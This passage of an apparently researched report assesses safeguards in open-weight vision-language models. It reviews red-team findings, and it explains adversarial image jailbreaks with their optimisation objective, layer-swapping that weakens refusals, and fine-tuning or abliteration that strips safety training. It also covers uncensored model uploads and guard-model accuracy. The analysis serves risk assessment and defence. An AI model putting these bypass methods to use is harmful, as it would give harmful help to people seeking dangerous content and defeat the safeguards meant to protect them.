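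This commercial interest is a reason to check the results, but not to dismiss them. Companies that sell security products often find real flaws, and Enkrypt AI acknowledges that such risks can occur in any multimodal model. The interest is more relevant to how the company presented its findings, since it led with the largest ratio. The company also withheld nearly all of its prompts and answers. That is right for material about child abuse, but outsiders can't easily repeat the test or check the reviewers' labels.

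Mistral did not dispute the figures when it replied to the press. Davies reports in *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation*, published by Euronews, that a spokesperson said the company had a zero-tolerance policy on child safety and would examine the results in detail. The spokesperson also called red-teaming for such material essential and said Mistral was "partnering with Thorn on the topic". Thorn, the child-protection organisation behind the commitment Mistral had joined, told Euronews that it was not currently working with Mistral on any red-teaming, although the two were in discussions.

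Davies dates that commitment to 2024, so Mistral had promised to assess the models it was hosting, which included Pixtral 12B, for child safety months before Enkrypt AI's test. The quoted remarks don't mention such an assessment, though the reply would have been a natural place to do so. Mistral may have run one and missed the problem, or found the problem and not yet fixed it.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, hosted Pixtral Large. AWS emphasised collaboration on safety measures, according to ITEdgeNews' *Enkrypt AI Releases Major Safety Report Exposing Novel Multimodal Attack*.

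## What does access to the image encoder add?

Most of the tests above need only a model's answers, so a tester can run them through a hosted service. A user with white-box access can also craft images that override the model's refusals, or can change how the language model processes the encoder's output.

### Why pixels are easier to adjust than words

A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels is made of 786,432 numbers, three for each pixel, and each number can take 256 values. Changing one number by a single step makes no visible difference. Because the steps are so small, an attacker can treat the numbers as continuous and use gradients to adjust all of them at once.

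Text is harder to adjust in this way. A language model reads it as tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed list, with no intermediate values between them. A gradient can suggest which replacements to try, but the attacker still has to test them. Text also offers far fewer options. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, estimate that a typical text attack with 20 tokens has about 10^100 possible versions, while a picture of this size has about 10^2,000,000. Even if an attacker can move each number by only one step up or down, there are about 10^375,000 possible pictures.

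In its general form, the attacker's problem is to find the change δ that will

maximise log p(y | x + δ, t; θ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the original picture, written as a list of numbers.
- δ is the list of changes to those numbers, and δᵢ is the change to the i-th number.
- t is the text prompt.
- y is the output the attacker wants.
- θ stands for the model's parameters, which the attacker leaves alone.
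- p(y | x + δ, t; θ) is the probability that the model produces y when it receives the altered picture and the prompt.
- ε is the largest change allowed to any one number.

For a small δ, the logarithm changes by roughly the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all the numbers, where gᵢ is the gradient for the i-th number. Each term is tiny, but there are 786,432 of them, and an attacker who knows the gradients can choose the sign of each δᵢ so that all the terms push the logarithm in the same direction. With random noise of the same size, most of the terms cancel.

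The bound ε keeps the altered picture looking like the original, which matters if a person or a filter might inspect it. Someone attacking a model on their own computer can ignore the bound. Schaeffer and colleagues used an objective without one. It combines the probabilities of many harmful answers to many requests, so that a single image also works for requests the attacker never included.

### Attacks on the whole model and on the encoder alone

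Solving this problem requires gradients through the whole model, because they are calculated backward from the answer through the language model, the connector and the image encoder to the pixels.

In an encoder-only attack, the attacker aims only to adjust a picture until the encoder's output resembles its output for some other picture, regardless of the model's answer. For example, an altered landscape might produce nearly the same vectors as a photograph of a weapon. The attacker never has to run the language model, which makes up about 97% of Pixtral's parameters.

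An image crafted using the encoder can look like a landscape to a person but carry the harmful half of a request to the model, while the typed half looks innocent. *Layer-wise Alignment* (Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which splitting requests between harmless text and a malicious image led models to answer them. But an encoder-only attack controls only what the language model receives, not how it responds, so refusal training may still work.

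Many developers build on the same public encoders. LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open-weight model, uses a version of CLIP, which OpenAI published. If a product contains an unmodified copy of a public encoder, an attacker can prepare attack images for the product using only that encoder, even if the developer keeps the language model secret.

Mistral trained Pixtral's encoder from scratch, so there is no particular reason to expect an image prepared on CLIP to produce the intended vectors in Pixtral. According to *Pixtral 12B*, the encoder also reads each image at its original size and shape, whereas developers usually optimise encoders for a fixed size, such as 336 by 336 pixels, and cut larger images into tiles.

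This protected Pixtral only until Mistral published the encoder with the rest of the model. Anyone can now use the encoder to prepare attack images, and any later product that keeps it unchanged will be exposed to them. Mistral's Ministral 3 models have an encoder of the same design, but that would not be enough for this attack if the weights differ.

### Images that worked on one model and failed on the next

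In 2023, several research groups showed that optimised images could make open-weight models give harmful answers. The obvious worry was that these images would also work on closed products. GCG, a text attack from the same year, set a precedent, since token strings prepared with it on open models also worked on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard.

Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, tested two of the 2023 image methods on 1,445 harmful questions. They prepared the images on MiniGPT-4, a small open model, and gave them to five other models. For comparison, they also tried a method that needs no gradients and shows the request as text in a picture. The table gives attack success rates, as judged by Meta's Llama Guard.

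| Model | No attack | Optimised images (two methods) | Words in a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (used to prepare the images) | 9.7% | 34.1% and 36.7% | 36.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17.9% | 15.8% and 17.1% | 25.9% |
| Fuyu | 8.7% | 6.8% and 6.3% | 34.9% |
| CogVLM | 7.0% | 9.7% and 8.4% | 16.4% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2.4% | 2.5% and 2.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4V (closed) | 0% | 0% and 0% | 0.1% |

The optimised images more than tripled the success rate on MiniGPT-4, but changed it by less than three percentage points on the other models, sometimes lowering it. The written words needed no access to any model and had a higher success rate than the optimised images on all four other open models.

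Qwen-VL-Chat had the lowest rates of the open models. Chen and colleagues credit the safety training of Qwen-Chat, the text model they believe Alibaba used to build Qwen-VL-Chat. This explanation is doubtful because Alibaba's paper describes starting from an unfinished version of Qwen-7B.

Schaeffer and colleagues searched for transferable images on a much larger scale, using more than 40 open models. Every image they optimised worked on the model they had prepared it on, whether or not the language model inside had received safety training. The images almost never worked on other models, even those with the same encoder or the same language model. Preparing an image on eight models at once took about as many steps as preparing it on one, and each of these images worked on all eight models but on none outside the group.

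These images were optimised to produce a particular answer, which depends on the connector and the language model as well as the encoder. This may explain why sharing an encoder made no difference. It also means the experiment doesn't show whether encoder-only attacks transfer between models with the same encoder.

The team then tried models that were nearly identical. Claude 3 Opus scored the answers for how harmful and helpful they were. Four models had started from the same weights but were trained on different amounts of image data. An image prepared on one of them scored about 87.5% on that model and raised the scores of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. Continued training on the same data also weakened the effect. An image prepared on a model after one pass through the data scored only about 40% after three passes, compared with roughly 30% with no attack.

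Some developers train the connector by itself before training it together with the language model, while others train both together from the start. Images prepared on a model trained jointly from the start did not transfer at all to an otherwise identical model whose connector was first trained alone. In all the other cases, attacking eight close relatives of a model at once produced images that worked almost perfectly on the model itself.

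Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transferable images are impossible. They had limited computing power and did not try more sophisticated methods. Still, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) notes that a separate team, Rando and colleagues, also failed to find transfer in 2024. Poor transfer may explain why Llama 3.2 Vision refused nearly all of TrustGen's optimised images.

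### Two explanations

Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that a great many images can break a given model, so the optimisation can settle on one that exploits that model's peculiarities. They think adding seven more models to the group doesn't narrow the choice enough to prevent this.

Gupta and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on where an attack enters the model. They start with a model that turns an input x into an internal vector φ(x) of H numbers and computes its output as the weighted sum w · φ(x). A second model applies the same rotation to both the internal vectors and the weights. The two models therefore give the same output for every input, and any change to the input affects both outputs equally.

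A change δ to the internal vector does not transfer between the two models. It shifts the first model's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, where Q is the rotation that relates their internal vectors. If Q is random, the second shift is as likely to go in the wrong direction as in the right one. For the δ that does the first model the most damage, the average size of the second shift is about √(2/(πH)) of the first, where H is the number of entries in the vector. Pixtral's language model uses vectors with 5,120 entries, which would leave about 1.1% of the effect.

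On this view, text is the input that all vision-language models share. An image works more like a change to the internal vectors, because it reaches the language model through a connector that differs between models. The analogy is only approximate, since real models are not random rotations of one another, but an experiment supports it. Gupta and colleagues optimised strings of text on pairs of vision-language models and tried them on 14 others, with success rates from 0% to 100%. The strings seemed to work better on models whose language model was related to those in the original pair, while sharing an image encoder made little or no difference.

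Gupta and colleagues have since made images that transfer between models whose internal vectors are closely aligned. A model lightly fine-tuned from a public base is therefore probably more vulnerable than an unrelated model to images prepared on that base.

### The ATLAS Challenge

The ATLAS Challenge, a 2025 competition, gives some idea of how much white-box access helps in practice. *Pushing the Limits of Safety* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 86 teams registered. Teams had to design a picture and a text of at most 100 words for each of a set of harmful requests. A language model judged the target models' answers, and a team's score was its average attack success rate across those models.

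| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Target models | Qwen2-VL 7B and InternVL2 8B, with full access | The same two, plus a third that teams could not inspect |
| Harmful requests | 180 | 150, longer and more complex |
| Teams on the leaderboard | 20 | 19 |
| Highest score | 96.95 | 93.56 |
| Median score | 77.5 | 64.0 |
| Lowest score | 50.00 | 17.11 |

The lower scores in the second phase don't show how much protection the lack of access gave, because the requests also became harder and two of the three models were still open to inspection. But withholding the third model's weights clearly didn't make it safe. The leaderboard has no separate scores for that model, but the overall scores imply a minimum success rate. A team that succeeded every time on the two open models and never on the third would score 66.7, so the winner's 93.56 required a success rate of at least 80.7% on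 the third model. The teams in second and third place needed at least 67%.

The leading teams managed this without gradients. The winner hid its requests in ordinary-looking diagrams and added well-known text tricks. The second-place team avoided white-box methods because it didn't know what the third model would be. The third-place team also avoided them, citing Schaeffer and colleagues' findings.

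The fifth-placed team did optimise its images. In its own tests on the Qwen model, whose weights it had, disguising the request succeeded 64.6% of the time, optimising the image 72.8%, and doing both 91.6%. Optimisation therefore added 27 points to what disguise achieved alone. In the second phase, the team scored 81.78, behind four teams that had relied on black-box methods, though differences in skill and in the disguises could also explain that.

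White-box access was therefore useful but not necessary against these fairly small models. Open weights helped the other teams too, because they could practice on the two public models as often as they liked before submitting entries for the hidden one.

### Reading the encoder at a different layer

All of these attacks leave the released model unchanged, but a user who has the weights can also change the connection between the encoder and the language model. The encoder is a stack of layers, each of which processes the vectors from the layer before. In LLaVA-1.5 it has 24 layers, and the language model was trained on the output of the second-to-last. Every layer produces vectors of the same size, so a user can pass on an earlier layer's output instead, without retraining the model or crafting an image.

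Bachu and colleagues tried this on LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 Vision, using harmful typed requests with harmless and mostly unrelated pictures. In their published examples, the models refuse when run normally but often comply when given vectors from a different layer. This is probably because safety training covered only vectors from the usual layer, so the language model has not learned to refuse when it receives others.

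For LLaVA-1.5, Bachu and colleagues report averages for three groups of layers. The first two columns of figures show how often Llama Guard and human raters judged the model's answers to harmful requests to be harmful. The last column shows the model's accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures.

| Layers read | Harmful, according to Llama Guard | Harmful, according to people | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
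|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 75.4% | 29.5% | 24.8% |
| 9–16 | 70.0% | 55.1% | 47.3% |
| 17–24 | 48.5% | 66.0% | 74.1% |

Llama Guard and the human raters rank the groups in opposite orders. The raters are probably more accurate, because answers based on early layers were sometimes incoherent and Llama Guard tended to flag them anyway. It once labelled a single Cyrillic letter unsafe. The three raters did not know which layer had produced an answer, and they agreed closely. On a second set of requests, however, they found the middle layers the most harmful, at 83.3%. Changing the layer fairly clearly weakens refusals, but which layers are worst is much less clear. The averages also give no separate figure for the usual layer, so they don't show how large the increase was.

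For Llama 3.2 Vision, the results appear only as charts, in which the attack success rate varies irregularly from layer to layer. Two of the sample answers suggest caution in interpreting this rate, because a weaker refusal doesn't always mean useful help. One begins by complying but does little more than restate the request, and the other describes a picture the user hadn't supplied. The loss of accuracy also matters, because a model that can no longer read images properly is of little use to someone who wants advice about their own photograph.

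Bachu and colleagues present their finding as a blind spot in safety training rather than a new jailbreak. Users could run into it by accident, since reading an earlier layer can make a model faster and combining several layers can make it more accurate. Further safety training with the earlier layers' vectors reduced the average rate of answers that people judged harmful from 50.2% to 16.7%. But this training works on one layer at a time, so the developer doing it would have to anticipate which layers users will choose. Pixtral's encoder also has 24 layers with outputs of equal size, so the same change is possible there, although Bachu and colleagues did not test it.

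### What a black-box test before release can show

In a black-box test, the developer sends pictures and prompts to a model and reads the answers, without using the model's gradients or changing its parts. Any attack that succeeds in such a test will also work for people who download the model, so the test gives a minimum for what users with white-box access can achieve. The ATLAS results suggest that this minimum can be high.

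Testing a model on a sample of pictures can't establish its maximum rate of harmful answers under attack. If 1,000 test pictures produce no harmful answers, the true rate for pictures of the same kind is probably below 0.3%. But an attacker with the gradients can construct a picture that does produce one, as Schaeffer and colleagues did for every model they attacked.

A low success rate with images prepared on other models is reassuring only for a closed model, whose attackers have to work that way.

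The developer of an open-weight model could run a white-box test before release. For most models the result is predictable, so it would be more useful to examine what the model can do once an image has overridden its refusals. This bears directly on an inability argument, which claims that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. A black-box test can't show what the model can do if the model refuses, or how it behaves when someone takes the image encoder's output from a different layer.

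Companies that build public services on published weights should test their products as attackers would, with images prepared on the exact weights they use.

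## How far does fine-tuning weaken or remove the safeguards?

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so its effects persist in the fine-tuned copy and in every copy made from it. An attacker who relies on an optimised image has to attach it to each harmful request, because the image doesn't change the model.

A model can lose refusals by accident, as when a company trains it to read invoices and later discovers that it also declines fewer harmful requests. Someone can also deliberately train or edit a model to remove its refusals, which is called safety removal. Accidental loss matters mainly to honest developers who rely on the model's original refusals, while safety removal matters more for judging what a release gives to people who intend harm.

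Researchers have studied how fine-tuning weakens or removes safeguards mostly in text models and in vision-language models from families other than Llama 3.2 Vision, Qwen-VL and Pixtral. Much about its effect on these three has to be inferred from that research.

### Why refusals are easy to change

Developers teach a model to refuse during post-training, after pretraining has given it most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning is the same kind of training that produced the refusals, so new examples can overwrite them.

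Meta's model card for Llama 3.2 Vision gives an idea of the proportions. It lists training time in hours on H100 chips, a common type of AI processor. For the 11B model, the two stages of pretraining took 147,000 and 98,000 hours. Post-training consisted of 896 hours of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and 224 hours of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The share of post-training was therefore

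(896 + 224) / (147,000 + 98,000 + 896 + 224) = 1,120 / 246,120 ≈ 0.46%.

For the 90B model, the same calculation gives 5,120 hours out of about 1.78 million, or 0.29%. Instruction tuning also used far less data than pretraining. Meta pretrained the models on 6 billion image-text pairs, whereas the instruction data included public datasets and a little over 3 million synthetic examples.

The 0.46% is only an upper limit on the computing that went into safety at this stage, because the same hours were also used to train the model to follow instructions and answer questions about pictures. It also leaves out the earlier safety training of Llama 3.1. Nor does it measure the computing needed to remove the refusals, which could be far less because removal doesn't require repeating the training that created them.

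Another reason is that refusal may depend on only a few directions in the model's internal vectors. A direction is a fixed pattern of change across the numbers in a vector. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) cites growing evidence that traits such as refusal and honesty each occupy a small number of directions. If so, a small change to the weights can have a large effect on refusals without changing most other abilities.

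Their own measurement supports this less well than it seems to. They found that ten directions accounted for 60–70% of the variation in the internal vectors of a model they had made harmful. But they did not subtract the original model's vectors, and a harmless model's vectors might be just as concentrated. Subtracting a single direction while the model ran reduced its harmfulness score by more than a quarter, which is stronger evidence.

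### Refusals lost by accident

Building a vision-language model can itself weaken refusals, because developers often retrain the language model to handle images. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on three early open models in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*. They sent the same text-only questions to each vision-language model and to the text model it was built from.

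The table shows results on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe questions and 250 harmless ones that only sound dangerous. Zong and colleagues counted a question as answered if the response contained no standard refusal phrase, so the figures show how often the models did not refuse but give little indication of how harmful the answers were.

| Vision-language model | Unsafe questions answered: text model | Unsafe questions answered: after vision training | Harmless questions answered: text model | Harmless questions answered: after vision training |
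|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 9.5% | 26.5% | 74.0% | 91.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 5.5% | 10.0% | 75.2% | 85.2% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 3.0% | 16.5% | 68.4% | 88.8% |

Fine-tuning made the models more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, the answer rates for the two kinds of request rose by almost the same amount, about 17 percentage points. A developer who checked only for needless refusals would have seen a clear improvement.

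Llama Guard flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's training data as harmful, including sexual material and jailbreaks. Zong and colleagues removed these examples and trained LLaVA again. The 7B model still answered 22.5% of the unsafe questions, more than twice the rate of its text model. The 13B model's rate fell to 6.5%, and it answered only two more questions than its text model. But when a simple jailbreak was added to a different set of requests, the gap between the 13B model and its text model was still large, at 63% against 50%.

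These results suggest that harmless data can weaken refusals too, although Llama Guard probably missed some harmful examples in the cleaned data.

The finding applies more directly to Qwen-VL, whose language model Alibaba retrained, than to Llama 3.2 Vision, whose language model Meta left unchanged. In a separate test, Zong and colleagues tried ten unmodified models, including Qwen-VL-Chat, and all of them often answered harmful requests about pictures. But they didn't compare Qwen-VL-Chat with the language model it was built on, so the test doesn't establish whether it had lost the ability to refuse or never learned it.

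A company that fine-tunes a finished model may also weaken its safeguards, even if the training data is harmless. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) covers three audio models and four harmless datasets. Fine-tuning raised the success rate of jailbreaks from single digits to as much as 87.12%. That figure is a worst case, because the harmless recordings were chosen for their closeness, presumably to harmful ones. Which kind of closeness mattered most depended on the design of the audio encoder. The design of an image encoder could matter in a similar way, but these audio results don't establish that.

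### Putting refusals back

If a little training can weaken refusals, it should also be able to restore them. Zong and colleagues built the VLGuard dataset for this purpose, with 2,000 images and about 3,000 pairs of instructions and answers. Some of the images are harmful in themselves. Each harmless image comes with one harmless and one harmful instruction, so the model has to learn to tell the two instructions apart.

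The repair took less than an hour on two A100 chips. The table shows how often LLaVA-1.5 7B answered each kind of request afterwards. All rows except the first and last include 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's original training.

| Additional training | Harmful request, harmless picture | Harmful picture | Harmful words inside a picture | Harmless text question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 72.6% | 90.4% | 91.2% |
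| Text-only safety data | 85.1% | 56.6% | 87.0% | Not reported |
| VLGuard | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 80.8% |
| VLGuard without ordinary examples | 0.5% | 0.0% | Not reported | 41.6% |

The rates in the first two columns are near zero partly because the test data resembled the training data. The pictures for both came from the same collections, and GPT-4V wrote the instructions for both. But the improvement was just as large on the test with words inside pictures, which came from other researchers.

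The text-only row is the most relevant to the releases discussed here. Safety training with text made LLaVA refuse harmful text requests, but hardly changed its answers to harmful requests with pictures. Meta doesn't disclose how many of the safety examples for Llama 3.2 Vision contained images. If few did, this result gives some reason to doubt that they were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests with pictures, although LLaVA is a much older and weaker model.

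VLGuard has worked less well on later models. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that VLGuard made InternVL2-8B harder to attack but noticeably less helpful. LLaVA kept its helpfulness in the same study, probably because the ordinary examples came from its own training data. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking fared much worse. It refused 21.0% of a set of harmless requests before VLGuard and 95.0% after it, according to results by Rong and colleagues cited in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

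Newer data can do better. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* reports that in its own experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B, refusals of one set of harmful requests rose from 45.7% to 79.9%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 15.3% to 24.7%. The increase in harmless requests refused is still a real drawback, and a fifth of the harmful requests got through. Repairs also only help developers who want a safe model.

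### Narrow training with broad effects

Gulati and Raval examined a case between accidental and deliberate weakening of safeguards, in which a company adapts a model to a narrow task using training data that contains harmful answers on that subject. They asked whether the model would also become harmful on other subjects.

The researchers used Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google that reads images. For the narrow task, they assembled about 1,800 photographs of faces, each with a question that invites a racial stereotype and an answer that supplies one. They fine-tuned both the language model and the image encoder in one pass over 1,500 of these examples.

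The tests were unrelated to the training subject. One used 250 everyday photographs with general questions about them, and the other used 150 text prompts about general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. Another AI model, GLM-4.6V, scored every answer from 0 to 100 for "misalignment", which covered harmful content, prejudice, deception and similar faults. Gulati and Raval collected three answers to each question and kept the worst score.

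| Version of Gemma 3 4B | Score with pictures | Score with text only |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.37 | Near zero |
| Fine-tuned, few adjustable parameters | 39.12 | 1.19 |
| Fine-tuned, main version | 70.71 | 41.19 |
| Main version after harmless fine-tuning | 40.79 | Not reported |
| Main version with one direction subtracted | 50.36 | Not reported |

A model trained to stereotype faces also gave hostile or prejudiced answers to ordinary questions about unrelated pictures. This damage depended on how many parameters the training could adjust, though the effect levelled off.

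The third column shows why text tests are not enough. With few adjustable parameters, the fine-tuned model appeared as safe as before on text but scored 39 with pictures. A company that repeated only its text tests after fine-tuning would have approved this model. Every training example included a picture, which made the picture test closer to the training, so the gap does not prove that vision is generally weaker. A model fine-tuned on harmful text might show the opposite pattern.

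The scores are probably somewhat high. They reflect only the worst of three answers, and averaging all three gives 55.23 for the main version instead of 70.71. The judge was also instructed to choose the higher range when in doubt. Some answers were more broken than harmful, such as one that received a 95 for describing a skydiving scene unrelated to the picture.

Gulati and Raval also mixed harmful and harmless examples, and report that 10% harmful data was enough to raise the score to 39.12, with a margin of 1.51. But they give the same score and margin for the version trained on entirely harmful data with few adjustable parameters. This may be a coincidence or a copying error, so neither figure should carry much weight until someone repeats the experiment. They report no model trained on harmless examples alone, so their results don't show how much of the damage came from the harmful answers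 and how much from fine-tuning itself.

Both repairs worked only in part. The first fine-tuned the damaged model on about 2,000 safe examples from an unrelated subject, because a company might not know which data had done the harm. This lowered the score by 42%, but left it about 30 times as high as the original model's. The second took the direction that separated the damaged model from the original and subtracted it from the damaged model's internal vectors. The best version of this lowered the score by 29%. Subtracting the same amount at a different layer left the score at 69.09, almost where it had started, probably because the answers became incoherent. Subtracting a direction also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who downloads the damaged model can run it without the correction.

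The study doesn't measure refusals. None of its test questions were harmful requests, so a model could score badly and still decline to help with a crime. The study also covers only one 4-billion-parameter model, a limitation Gulati and Raval acknowledge. Its results are a good reason to test Llama 3.2 Vision, Qwen-VL and Pixtral with pictures after fine-tuning, but they don't provide an estimate of how much those models would change.

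### Deliberate removal takes little effort

Someone who wants to remove refusals can choose the most effective data, so deliberate removal should take less training than accidental loss. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports tests of text models fine-tuned on only ten harmful examples. A 2-billion-parameter Google model then refused less than 30% of harmful requests, and attacks on it succeeded more than 70% of the time on all three benchmarks. Attacks also had a high success rate against Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

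Removing safeguards costs little for larger models too. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that stripped most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter text model for under $200. Some training methods are meant to make removal harder, but Meta's card and the papers on Qwen2-VL and Pixtral don't describe any. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested modified text models and found that newer releases were not uniformly harder to strip of refusals than older ones, so developers can't count on progress alone to solve the problem.

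### Modified copies on public repositories

Most people who want a model without refusals don't need to remove the safeguards themselves, because others have already uploaded such models. The largest recent count is in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The company searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and found 3,471 originals whose makers had intentionally removed safeguards. It also found 8,164 compressed copies of such models, which are easier to run on ordinary computers.

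A rough calculation from 10a Labs' shares by family gives Llama and Qwen models about 30% of the repositories each, and Mistral models about 9%. Llama's share is that high even though Meta's licence, at least for Llama 3.2, forbids removing safeguards.

These figures include text models and do not count models that read images separately, so they do not show how many modified copies of Llama 3.2 Vision, Qwen-VL or Pixtral were available in March 2026. There may have been fewer copies of these than of popular text models, since vision-language models are a smaller category, but 41% of all the entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a range that includes the 7B version of Qwen2-VL.

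Makers published about 89 new originals a month until late 2025, and about 338 a month after a program that automates the process appeared. Deleting an upload achieves little because other people have usually copied it. For example, one prolific copier's account is no longer on Hugging Face, but 10a Labs found that versions of its models remained available elsewhere.

A repository's name or description shows what the uploader claims, usually that the model is "uncensored". 10a Labs used an AI classifier to sort the search results and discarded about 30% as irrelevant. It did not check the classifier against human labels or test whether the models refused requests. One company that had commissioned a modified Mistral text model reported that the model refused only 2.2% of requests, but a seller's figure needs an independent check.

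Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face in 2025 and sent unsafe requests to 20 representative modified models. They complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models, so the labels are broadly accurate. Model size made little difference.

The exact figures are less certain. 10a Labs, citing an earlier version of the study, gives a compliance rate of 74.1%. The article's introduction excludes multimodal models, but its methods section includes ones that produce text, so it is unclear how many of the 8,608 repositories contain models that accept images. Sokhansanj (2026) has since published a two-page annotation to the article, which anyone relying on these numbers should check.

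None of these studies reports how a modified copy of Llama 3.2 Vision, Qwen-VL or Pixtral responds to harmful requests with pictures, or how well it still reads images. Based on the results for text models, such copies probably comply much more often than a well-trained original. But text tests missed damage that appeared with pictures in Gulati and Raval's experiment, and they could just as well miss cases where a model still refuses harmful requests with pictures.

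Evidence about actual use is also thin because developers can't monitor models that people run locally, as the American radio station WYSU (2026) reports. 10a Labs instead looked at software published on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended such models. It classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

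### What removal adds to a model that already complies

Removing refusals can only affect requests that the model would have refused. Suppose a model complies with a share c of harmful requests, refuses a share r, and fails in some other way on the rest. If removal eliminates every refusal and changes nothing else, the model will comply with at most a share c + r of harmful requests.

In Enkrypt AI's test, Pixtral produced harmful content for 90% of the weapons prompts, so removing its safeguards could have raised that rate by at most 10 percentage points. Removing safeguards could have a much larger effect on Llama 3.2 Vision 90B, whose mean refusal rate in TrustGen's jailbreak tests was 79.2%.

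The share f can be large as well. *Seeing the Threat* (2025) reports that an unmodified Llama 3.2 Vision complied with only 4% of harmful requests, and attributes this to cautious safety training. But only about 20% of the responses were full or partial refusals, and in the other 76% the model failed to follow the instruction. Removing every refusal would therefore have raised compliance to 24% at most. The proportions varied a lot between sets of requests. On AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions, 58% of the responses were full or partial refusals and 33% were failures to follow the instruction.

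This limit is reliable only for changes that affect nothing but refusals. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to follow instructions better, which would turn some of its failures into harmful answers. Llama 3.2 Vision might then comply with far more than 24% of the requests in that test. The answers might still not be useful to a criminal, because removing a model's refusals doesn't add to its expertise.

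Removing the safeguards makes compliance more reliable, even when the original model already complies often. Suppose a harmful project takes five requests, each depending on the previous answer. If the chances of compliance are independent, a model that complies 60% of the time will get through all five about 8% of the time, while one that complies 95% of the time will do so about 77% of the time. The practical difference is smaller because users of the original model can retry or rephrase refused requests, though this takes more patience and skill.

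A test of the released model is therefore a better guide to a stripped copy when the original rarely refused. Pixtral rarely refused in the weapons test, so its released and stripped versions probably behave much alike. For Llama 3.2 Vision, a low rate of harmful answers could badly understate how often a stripped copy would give them.

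## Can guard models published with the weights make up for lost safeguards?

A guard model is separate from the main model, so fine-tuning the main model doesn't change it. If a company accidentally weakens the main model's refusals this way, it can still block some harmful answers by running a guard.

### Before and after the main model

A guard model can filter inputs or outputs. In input filtering, it labels the user's text and picture before the main model answers, and the service blocks the request if the label is "unsafe". In output filtering, it labels the main model's answer before the user sees it. Output filtering takes more computing, but it allows a harmful request to get a safe answer from the main model.

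Answers are also easier to judge than requests. Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, give the example of a user who sends a picture of several objects and asks "how do I buy this". Whether the request is harmful depends on which object the user means, and the answer usually makes that clear.

Meta recommended Llama Guard 3 Vision as the guard model for Llama 3.2 Vision. Meta made it by fine-tuning the 11B version of Llama 3.2 Vision to output "safe" or "unsafe" and to list any hazards. Its 13 hazard categories include violent crime, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, self-harm and false information about elections. Naming a real person from a photograph counts as a privacy violation, even if the name is wrong.

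The guard's training set had 22,500 examples for classifying prompts and 40,034 for classifying answers. People wrote the prompts, and Meta's Llama models generated the answers, including harmful ones obtained with jailbreaks. Either people or Llama 3.1 405B labelled the examples. Because the guard was trained on Llama's answers, it may be less accurate on answers from Pixtral or Qwen-VL.

### Results on Meta's own test

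Besides precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that the guard flags), Meta reports two other measures:

- F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the guard flags.

| Model | Items labelled | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
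|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Requests | 89.1% | 62.3% | 73.3% | 5.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Answers | 96.1% | 91.6% | 93.8% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o | Requests | 54.4% | 84.3% | 66.1% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o | Answers | 57.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% | 24.3% |

The guard missed more than a third of the harmful requests but fewer than a tenth of the harmful answers. The comparison with GPT-4o is rather favorable to the guard, because Meta had trained the guard on these categories and, when GPT-4o refused to classify an item, counted the refusal as an "unsafe" label.

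The guard would also struggle to match its 96% precision in a real product. The published figures imply that about 30% of the answers in Meta's test were harmful. Suppose only 1% of a product's answers are harmful, or 1,000 out of 100,000. With the same recall and false-positive rate, the guard would catch 916 of them and wrongly flag 1,584 harmless answers, so its precision would be about 37%. A deployer would have to accept these false alarms or have people check the flagged answers.

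### Later tests with much lower scores

All of these figures come from an internal test set that outsiders can't examine, and Meta's later results suggest that the test was fairly easy. In April 2025, Meta released Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter guard that accepts several images at once. Meta made it by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, one of its larger models, and training the result on about three times as much text-only data as data combining text and images.

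NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, which reproduces Meta's card, gives results from another internal test. The table is missing its labels, but the surrounding text implies that Llama Guard 4 caught 41% of harmful answers to prompts with one image, with an F1 of 38%. It also implies that Llama Guard 3 Vision's recall was 10 points lower, or about 31%, compared with 91.6% in the 2024 paper.

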